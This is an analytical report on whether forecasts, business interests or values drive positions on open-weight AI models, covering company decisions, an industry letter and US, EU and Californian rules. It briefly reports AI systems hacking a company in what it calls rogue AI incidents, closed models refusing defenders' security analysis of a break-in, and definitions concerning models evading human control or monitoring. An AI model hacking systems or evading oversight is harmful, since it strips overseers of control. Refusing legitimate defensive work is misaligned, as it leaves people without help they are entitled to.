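A correlation can also come from the wording. One of Field's statements, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves attention. Someone who expects AGI in 40 years and thinks that is soon enough to worry about has no good way to answer. Researchers who compare the answers with a preference for rapid development are partly measuring the same attitude twice.

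Finally, capability may be the wrong forecast to measure. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts' public statements into three groups, two of which expect superintelligence soon. The first of these two thinks that whoever builds superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else, while the second expects humanity to lose control of it. The first view gives a government a reason to race and the second a reason to stop, but their capability forecasts are nearly the same, so a survey that asked only about dates would put them together.

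### A survey that would test the claim

A good test would need separate questions about each step between a forecast and a decision. The answers should be probabilities or definite choices where possible, because two people can agree that a risk is "serious" even when their estimates of its probability differ a hundredfold.

| What to measure | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Capability | How likely is it that by the end of 2028 a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon? |
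| Control | If AI becomes better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, how likely is it that people could still shut it down? |
| Marginal risk | How much would publishing such a model's weights raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack within five years? |
| Concentrated power | If one organisation alone held the model, how likely is it that its leaders would use it to take power unlawfully? |
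| Values | How likely would a deadly accident have to be before a scientist should keep a useful discovery secret? |
| View on release | Should the developer publish this model now, after six months of work by defenders, or never? |
| View on centralization | How many independent organisations should be able to build frontier models? |

The question about values leaves AI out so that respondents' forecasts cannot affect their answers. It matters because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about policy if they tolerate different levels of risk. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that whether the benefits of openness outweigh the added risk depends on decision-makers' tolerance for risk, even for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

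With these answers, researchers could apply the release inequality to each person and check whether it predicts the choice that person made. They could then swap answers between people. For example, someone who puts p at 0.01% and has a threshold of 0.15% favours release, while someone who puts p at 1% and has a threshold of 0.25% favours restriction. If they swapped thresholds, neither would change sides, but if they swapped forecasts, both would. Repeating this for many random pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from p and how much from the threshold. Part of the threshold is itself a forecast about the abuse of power, so the survey needs a separate question about that.

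Researchers could test cause and effect by varying the facts they give respondents. METR (2025) tried something similar with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. It asked, for example, how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. A survey on openness could describe a model and ask whether its developer should publish the weights. The description could randomly vary whether the model could help a novice make a weapon, whether a similar open model already existed, and who would control the model if it stayed closed. Because of the random assignment, any consistent difference in the answers would come from the description. The order of the questions should vary too. If people gave higher estimates of risk after they had endorsed restriction, that would be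 evidence that policy views influence forecasts.

The sample should come from lists that nobody joined because of their opinions on AI, such as conference authors, security staff and vaccine researchers, as well as people who build open-weight models. The researchers could also pay a random sample of non-respondents to answer two or three questions, to see whether they think differently. A survey with 111 respondents, as in Field's, has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.26 or stronger. With 264 respondents, that threshold falls to about 0.17. Finding differences between professions would take many more people.

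The easiest way to start testing whether forecasts drive policy views would be to add a few policy questions to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose members already update their forecasts. Researchers could also resurvey the people who told Grace and colleagues in 2023 that AI was 27 years from solving famous mathematical problems. Many of them have probably changed their forecasts since then. If forecasts drive policy views, the people who changed their forecasts most should also have changed their views on openness most, and their forecasts should have changed first. If their forecasts have shifted by decades but their views on openness have not changed, something else is determining those views.

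## Whether commercial interests or values explain the positions better

No survey has tracked both people's forecasts of AI capability and their views on openness, but OpenAI and Meta have both publicly changed their positions on it, and their leaders gave reasons at the time. One can compare the timing of each change with the company's forecasts and with what it was selling.

### How OpenAI closed its models and partly reopened them

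OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to publish code and to share any patents with the world. In January 2016, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an essay in which Scott Alexander had asked whether AI should be open. Sutskever reasoned that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who owned enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but should keep sharing in the meantime because that helped it recruit.

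Sutskever wrote this in a private email before OpenAI had anything to sell. OpenAI released the email only in 2024, during a legal fight with Musk. It is good evidence that in his case the forecast came before OpenAI's business did. Self-interest also played a part, but in 2016 it favoured openness.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Between those dates, it set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Commercial interest alone would probably have made OpenAI more secretive by November, so the staged release fits better with concern about misuse. The evidence is modest, though, because GPT-2 was worth little as a product.

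From 2020, OpenAI's forecast for AI is harder to separate from its commercial interests. That January, OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power. The need for computing power eventually led the company to raise billions from Microsoft, according to Contrary Research, which writes for investors. When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June, it sold access to the model and kept the weights private. It said that the revenue would help pay for research and that selling access would make it easier to respond to misuse.

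A company that expects larger models to be far more capable will want a great deal of money to build them, and selling access is one way to get it. That expectation can therefore lead the company to close its models even if nobody there fears misuse.

In March 2023, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. He expected it to become obvious to everyone within a few years that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise", a remark that Björkegren also quotes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. But when the interviewer asked why OpenAI had disclosed so little about its new model GPT-4, he said that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later. By his own account, then, commercial interests explain the GPT-4 decision better than safety concerns do, although he justified the long-term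 policy by his forecast.

Altman reversed part of this on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published its R1 model. He wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't its highest priority. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss that August, after testing how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Two days later, the company launched GPT-5 without releasing its weights.

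Altman had not lowered his forecast of AI's abilities. Earlier in January he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. This case therefore doesn't fit a simple rule that higher forecasts lead to more restriction. But people could now download a strong model from DeepSeek, so a similar one from OpenAI would add less risk. DeepSeek's release also weakened OpenAI's commercial reason for secrecy, since customers had an alternative. (Björkegren cites two papers which found that open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability.) Both changes happened at the same time, and either could explain why OpenAI released gpt-oss.

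### Meta's changes of position

When LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023, Meta tried to remove copies, then published the weights of Llama 2 that July. In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system, and argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also thought that large institutions with more computing power could keep small bad actors in check.

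Mark Zuckerberg also gave commercial reasons for publishing Meta's models. He said Meta would not lose much revenue by publishing them because it did not make its money by selling access to models. He also did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed platform, as it had depended on Apple's. But in April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if a qualitative change in what they could do made release irresponsible.

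A year later he seemed to apply that limit. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what to open source. The forecast explanation predicts this, and he had stated the condition in advance.

But Meta's business had also changed. The company had delayed its largest Llama 4 model by months and planned to spend $72 billion on AI infrastructure. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* relayed a CNBC report that Llama's struggles had made Zuckerberg question whether Meta's AI should remain open. If that report is right, he had a business reason to close the models, unrelated to their danger.

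In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He still expected people to be using superintelligence within a few years, so his forecast was at least as high as in 2025. But he now told reporters that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). He said this days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). His forecast of AI capability cannot explain why he stressed caution in 2025 and wide distribution in 2026.

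Meta's releases that autumn matched its commercial interests more closely than the position in its essay. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in September the company would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. In October it published Muse Spark Open, by far the strongest American open-weight model at the time, a few days after launching a more capable closed model called Muse Wonder. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement to use the open model in their products. Other developers use such terms to collect a share of the revenue from hosting.

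By then, Zuckerberg's 2024 reason for openness no longer fully applied. In his essay, he promises free versions for billions of people, but also an auction in which customers can pay for more computing. Once Meta plans to charge for its best models, giving away their weights would lose it some revenue. He might reply that Muse Wonder is also more dangerous to publish, and Meta did give Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release. But if concentrated control is the greatest danger, releasing the weights of the most capable model would do the most to reduce it.

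| Change | Forecast or estimate of risk | Business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plans to become less open, 2016 | Sutskever fears a sudden jump in ability | Nothing to sell; openness helps hiring |
| OpenAI delays GPT-2, then publishes it, 2019 | Fears misuse, then finds little | New for-profit arm and Microsoft's money |
| OpenAI keeps GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed, 2020–2023 | Expects larger models to be far more capable | Sells access to pay for training |
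| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, 2025 | Expects AGI, but similar open models already exist | DeepSeek has narrowed its lead |
| Meta becomes more careful, 2025 | Expects superintelligence and new dangers | Llama is struggling and spending is rising |
| Meta opens one model and closes a better one, 2026 | Expects superintelligence and fears centralization most | Plans to charge for heavy use |

The table has one clear case in which a forecast came first, in 2016, and one in which the company acted against its apparent commercial interest, in 2019. Both explanations fit every later row, but commercial interest also explains which models the companies kept closed. When OpenAI and Meta each released an open and a closed model within days of each other, the open one was the weaker.

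### The letter of July 2026

A company's choices about its own models may differ from what it asks of governments. The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes it possible to compare companies' positions, because many companies with different businesses had to decide whether to sign it in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

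The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and cannot easily trace modified versions. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

A recent event gives this argument some support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the July break-in, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines. The episode shows that a defender can need an open model, but not that defenders gain more than attackers overall.

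The signatories don't forecast how capable AI will become, and they don't discuss biological weapons or loss of control. They oppose "premature" restrictions and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This wording let people sign even if they held very different beliefs about how capable AI can become. It also contains a judgement about risk, because a government that waits for demonstrated harm will act after the model weights that caused it are public.

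The first 25 signatories fitted the commercial explanation almost perfectly. They included chip and server makers, cloud and security companies, software firms and venture funds, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that these three would gain most from a crackdown.

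吕 (2026) examined the signatories' interests in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open models, partly to make its hardware the industry standard. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing power and does not want to depend on one supplier. Venture funds back start-ups that cannot afford to train large models. 吕 took OpenAI's refusal to sign as proof that it was defending its commercial position.

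OpenAI signed almost immediately. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published later on the same day as the Yicai article, lists it among 32 signatories. By 26 July there were 50, including Google but not Amazon. IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) cited Forbes's explanation for Amazon's absence, which was that Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor. Two days later, State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon had signed. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

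| Company | Commercial interest | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips that run open models | Signed on 24 July |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing; owns a large share of OpenAI | Signed on 24 July |
| Replit | Builds products on other companies' models | Signed on 24 July |
| OpenAI | Sells closed models | Signed within about a day |
| Google | Sells closed models; rents out computing | Signed by 26 July |
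| Amazon | Rents out computing; largest investor in Anthropic | Signed by 28 July |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models | Did not sign |

Revenue predicted which companies would sign first much better than which would eventually sign. Twice, commentators attributed a company's absence to its finances, and the company signed within days. Signing can also have a commercial motive. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may have feared the government deciding which models companies can offer. That is plausible, since officials had recently forced Anthropic's best models off the market. But if commercial interest can explain both signing and refusing, it did not predict either.

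The signatures are also weak evidence of what the companies wanted, because no signatory promised to publish anything, and OpenAI and Google continued to sell closed models. OpenAI may have given up slightly more by endorsing the passage on distillation. The signatories defend the practice as a normal technique, while Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation. But the signatories also leave room for action against unlawful copying. A pledge to publish each frontier model after a year would have been much stronger evidence.

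### Cases that revenue does not explain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depended on closed models, as Axios noted, but only Anthropic refused to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, so their commercial interests were even more alike. Those interests explain their different choices less well than Amodei's stated doubt that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A sceptic could answer that customers choose Anthropic partly for its reputation for caution, so even an unpopular refusal might be good for business.

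Amodei also opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese open models, although he acknowledges in Anthropic's July statement that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. A company concerned only with revenue would welcome the ban. His other proposals fit Anthropic's commercial interests better, since chip controls and action against distillation would both slow its Chinese competitors.

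David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it uses fear to obtain rules that only a large company can easily follow. Amodei replies that the rules he supports often exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). His reply answers the accusation for small start-ups, but less well for the publisher of a model like Kimi K3, a company large enough to compete with Anthropic and too large to be exempt.

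The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July are another difficult case. Many staff at the frontier laboratories own shares, which could lose value if the race slowed. A slower race could also protect the companies already in front, so self-interest could still have been a motive, but people who cared only about money would have had little reason to take the risk.

Many participants sell no models. Mowshowitz objected in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that open frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. Artzi admits in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that academics have something to gain from open models. He calls them a lifeline for university research, including his own at Cornell, and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind. That interest might help explain why many academics support openness, but not why Bostrom and Seger, who did academic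 research, argued for restricting some of what such research could use.

### Liberty, power and acceptable risk

Kahn quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Both men expect it to be powerful. In the release inequality, Amodei is more concerned about p × L and Sacks about K, so their capability forecasts could be identical.

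Zuckerberg makes a similar but longer argument, appealing to liberty, open inquiry and free enterprise. He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are now.

The example works because lawyers on opposite sides cancel each other out, but tools for making a virus don't, since one person's virus gives nobody else immunity. Zuckerberg recognises that biology may differ, and calls for humility because there are few precedents. He then notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He is using that record to forecast misuse, so even his openly value-based case depends on p being low. Platformer objects that he treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when people may be unable to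 control the systems at all.

People can also come to fear concentrated power more without changing their values. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over whether it could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Lambert said the conflict could become a major turning point in how people see open models. Someone who wanted open weights more after that dispute may only have learned that governments will put heavy pressure on a company that controls a powerful model.

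A person can worry about corporate power as much as Zuckerberg does and still conclude that no company should be free to publish whatever it likes. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that letting more people use AI is different from letting them help build it, share its profits or take part in decisions about it. Meta's free assistant would spread use while leaving Meta in charge. Publishing a model's weights goes further because people can modify the model, but the developer still decides alone to expose everyone else to the risk. Seger would rather give the public more say in such decisions.

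Tolerance for risk is a value in a stricter sense, because people can differ over it while agreeing on every number. In the earlier example, B + K is 15 and L is 10,000. Suppose two people both put p at 0.12%, which makes the expected harm 12. The first weighs the harm at 12 and favours release, which has a net benefit of 3. The second gives a catastrophe twice that weight, so the harm counts as 24 and release has a net loss of 9. Doubling the weight halves the threshold from 0.15% to 0.075%.

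The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) shows that people can write a great deal together without agreeing on policy. Its writing group included Seger, Kapoor, Bommasani and two Forethought researchers, and Narayanan and Hinton were among its senior advisers. The report sets out evidence on the risks but makes no specific policy recommendations, leaving decision-makers to judge how much risk to tolerate. The contributors may differ about facts as well as values, since the report often records a factual disagreement without settling it.

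### Forecasts that suit a position

This report has so far described forecasts shaping positions, but people may also adopt forecasts that support what they already want. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, told American senators that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, meaning that nobody can explain how AI models reason, and he used this to argue that open models were secure. Researchers had not solved the problem. The claim suited him as an investor who opposed restrictions, though he may well have believed it.

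The same suspicion applies to people who sell closed models. LeCun has accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers since GPT-2, and some of the fears about that model did turn out to be excessive. But a wrong forecast that helps its author is not necessarily dishonest. People also choose employers that fit their beliefs. Someone who thinks open models are safe is more likely to join a company that publishes them, and their forecast will then suit their employer even though the job did not cause it.

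Following people as they change jobs helps to separate the influence of commercial interests from that of values. Sutskever's forecast has changed much less than his employers and their finances. He expressed the same basic worry in 2016, when OpenAI had no product, and in 2023, when it had a very valuable one. He has since left to found another company, and Willison lists him among the signatories of the pacing letter.

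Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 but supported its successor in 2025, after new models that reason step by step had impressed him. He joined OpenAI only in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), so the job cannot easily explain the change. But the second bill was also milder, which gave him another reason to support it. In the summer of 2026, he warned that a world dominated by open-weight models might end with the state providing AI, and called this a "dystopian hellscape". Because he then worked for a company that sells closed models, this warning is harder to interpret than his change of mind in 2025. He later said he was not asking the government to discourage Chinese models.

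Private statements are useful for a similar reason. An email its author never expected to publish is less likely to be advocacy, although people also deceive themselves in private. Actions that set a company back are useful evidence too. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. A company that had invented the danger to impress regulators would have had little reason to delay its own products, unless it expected worse treatment if it carried on.

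Forecasters' errors could provide a more systematic test. Suppose employees of open and closed developers each estimate the chances of 50 possible incidents involving open models, and ten of the incidents happen. Accurate forecasts would average about 20%. If employees of open developers average 10% and those of closed developers 35%, each group has erred in the direction that suits its employer. Researchers could then ask both groups questions that don't bear on regulation, such as how well models will score in mathematics next year. If the groups were equally accurate on those questions and differed only on incidents, general optimism or pessimism about AI would be a poor explanation for the difference.

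Even that result would not show whether the employer had shaped the forecasts or attracted people who already held them. To find out, researchers would have to collect people's forecasts before they joined the employer and again a year later, and compare the changes with those of similar people who did not change jobs.

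## How laws and official policies build in capability estimates

A government that regulates AI has to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover, so its rules contain an estimate of capability even if officials never state one. Leaving every model unregulated also depends on an estimate that the harm from publishing the weights will be acceptable. But governments also have other motives, such as helping their own companies or weakening a rival's, and these can lead to the same rules as a capability estimate would.

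### The American decision to wait

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order asking the Commerce Department for advice on powerful open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises on communications policy, collected 332 public comments and replied the following July. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to show either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA therefore advised against restrictions for now but wanted to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

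Biden's order applied to models with at least tens of billions of weights that did very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. NTIA saw a weakness in the size requirement, because newer models with fewer than 10 billion weights could match older, larger ones.

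NTIA judged the danger from the models of 2024 to be low. It found that none of them, open or closed, gave people more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet already did, and it considered the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain. It assessed marginal risk by comparing open-weight models with closed models, existing open models and other technologies. It added that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to publish another.

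NTIA was much less sure about future models. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. It suggested watching the best closed models for early signs of danger, since open models usually reach similar performance within months or years. It also asked the government to measure that lag.

This plan works only if officials can act before open models catch up with closed ones. Suppose evaluators take one month to recognise a dangerous ability in a closed model, and the government takes another nine to bring a rule into force. If open models are five months behind, the rule takes effect five months after open weights with that ability are released. NTIA wanted officials to agree on benchmarks and hire experts in advance, which would shorten the delay. Even so, its advice better suits someone who expects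 dangerous abilities to develop gradually than someone who expects a jump.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general. It covered models whose training cost at least $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It also covered modified versions on which someone else had spent $10 million or more.

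Critics, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, argued that the bill would discourage developers from sharing open-source software, the public broadcaster KQED reported. One concern was that the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which they cannot do for copies that other people have downloaded. The final bill largely avoided this problem by applying the requirement only to models that developers "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

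The clause that mattered more for open weights barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a version derived from it, would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. Like Amodei's proposed tests, this standard would have been harder for publishers of open models to meet, because they would have had to account for further training by strangers.

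How much the clause would have restricted open models therefore depended on how capable they became. Meta's largest open model at the time was below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the bill would not have covered it. Someone who expected later models to stay harmless could predict that the clause would block nothing, though developers might still have held back, fearing how a court would interpret "unreasonable". Someone who expected them to become dangerous would have wanted the clause for that reason.

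In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) explained why he vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that AI would stay weak. He objected that a threshold based on cost and computing power might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

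Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe this explanation, because Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. Newsom also had economic reasons to be cautious, and he opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The veto is therefore poor evidence of what he expected AI to become, but his objection to the threshold has held up well.

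### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For many language models, a rough estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments the model learns from. The computers perform about two operations per weight to process each fragment, and about four more to work out how to adjust that weight. Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. (Many newer models use only some of their weights for each fragment, and only those count towards N.)

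Lawmakers like training compute as a measure of capability because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Until recently, models trained with more compute were also generally more capable. But compute measures capability only indirectly. A developer who finds a better training method gets a more capable model from the same number of operations, and one who uses distillation may need far fewer operations to reach the same capability.

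The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses training compute to decide when an open model loses its exemption from some documentation rules. Developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free licence do not have to prepare the technical documents that closed developers must provide to regulators and business customers, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends if the model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

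Above that threshold, the publisher must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights, but these duties are hard to fulfil for downloaded copies.

The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer may argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it or change the threshold. The Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As newer models improve, a developer could argue that an older model no longer qualifies, even though it can help an attacker as much as before.

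| Rule | Threshold in training operations | Main effect above it | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | Developers report to the government | Same reporting; NTIA studies whether to go further |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Developers test models and reduce serious risks | Exemption from some duties ends |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶, and a cost of $100 million | Developers prepare safety plans and can shut models down | No duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control |
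| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Developers publish safety information and report some incidents | Same duties as for closed models |

The two thresholds reflect different estimates of when danger begins. No model known to the public in 2023 had passed 10²⁶ operations, so the American threshold fits a belief that the danger would come with the next generation. The European threshold was low enough to cover Llama 3.1 and a few other 2024 models. Part of the difference may have nothing to do with forecasts, because the European threshold triggers more demanding duties for the largest developers, few of which are European.

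### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, challenged the compute thresholds, arguing that compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in training methods.

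Kaplan's figure seems to count the same operations as California's law. SB 53, the narrower bill that Newsom signed in 2025, includes in its total any later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes this later training too. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some were among the best in the world.

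The thresholds may still cover the most dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that "most" could still be accurate if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is only a guess, but if it is right, the law covers the leading models but not those just behind them. Kaplan's statement also doesn't show that any of these models fell below the European threshold, which is ten times lower.

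A fixed threshold becomes less protective as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach a given ability. A model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would take 10²⁶ in 2026 and no longer exceed California's threshold. About two years later, it would take 10²⁵ and no longer exceed Europe's. This matters especially for open weights, because the developers who publish them can copy efficient methods that others have already found.

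The same progress makes central control harder. BackslashN worries that many proposed international agreements assume inspectors can find any computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If smaller clusters are enough, a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He estimates that matching the first version of Fable might take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the improved methods of 2026.

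OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested in November that laboratories limit their own progress using a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. People often express it as *perplexity*. A perplexity of seven means the model is about as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

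In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. Comparisons between the companies are rough because they measure loss on different texts. A limit on loss alone might also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could make models harder to align.

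Compute and loss are also weak measures for an open model because anyone who downloads the weights can apply more reinforcement learning, and the original developer's figures will not show what the model can do afterwards. Anthropic would rather combine tests of a finished model's abilities, its skill at escaping monitoring, and AI's role in building new systems. Such tests would be more informative than counting operations, but a regulator could not run them until there was a model to test.

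California could respond soon, because SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. When the law was new, Orrick expected that more developers might cross the threshold as computing improved. Kaplan's figures are evidence of the opposite problem, that very capable models no longer reach it.

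SB 53 also sets a threshold for incidents, and the break-in at Hugging Face fell below it. California officials said the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute treats a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. This threshold makes sense if small failures reveal little about larger ones. People who expect much more capable systems would especially want to hear about small failures, because they may not be able to recover from a large one.

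Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the first. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law. The company had been forecasting very capable AI for years, but an actual failure changed its public position in about a month.

### American policy from 2025 to 2026

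The Trump administration supported open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It let developers decide whether to publish weights, but wanted the government to create a supportive environment for those who did. Its main reason was commercial and strategic. Open models could become global standards in business and research, and the administration wanted those standards to be American. This implies that open models will be important, but not that they will be harmless. In the same plan, the administration told government evaluators to test frontier models for national security risks.

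NTIA and the Action Plan therefore reached similar conclusions from different premises. NTIA's advice depended mostly on a low estimate of present risk, so evidence of serious misuse would count directly against it. The plan's case depended more on competition. Wider use of Chinese open models would strengthen the case for American ones, even if both had become more dangerous. In the release inequality, NTIA's argument was mainly about p, while the plan's was mainly about B.

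Less than a year later, the government restricted closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

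Officials seem to have thought the models were unusually capable, since they did not require licences for weaker ones. But the requirement depended on users' nationality, so a German hospital would have needed a licence and an American criminal would not. A rule aimed mainly at misuse would have depended on what users were doing, and one aimed at loss of control would have covered Anthropic's own use of the models. The requirement fits better with a wish to preserve an American advantage over foreign rivals.

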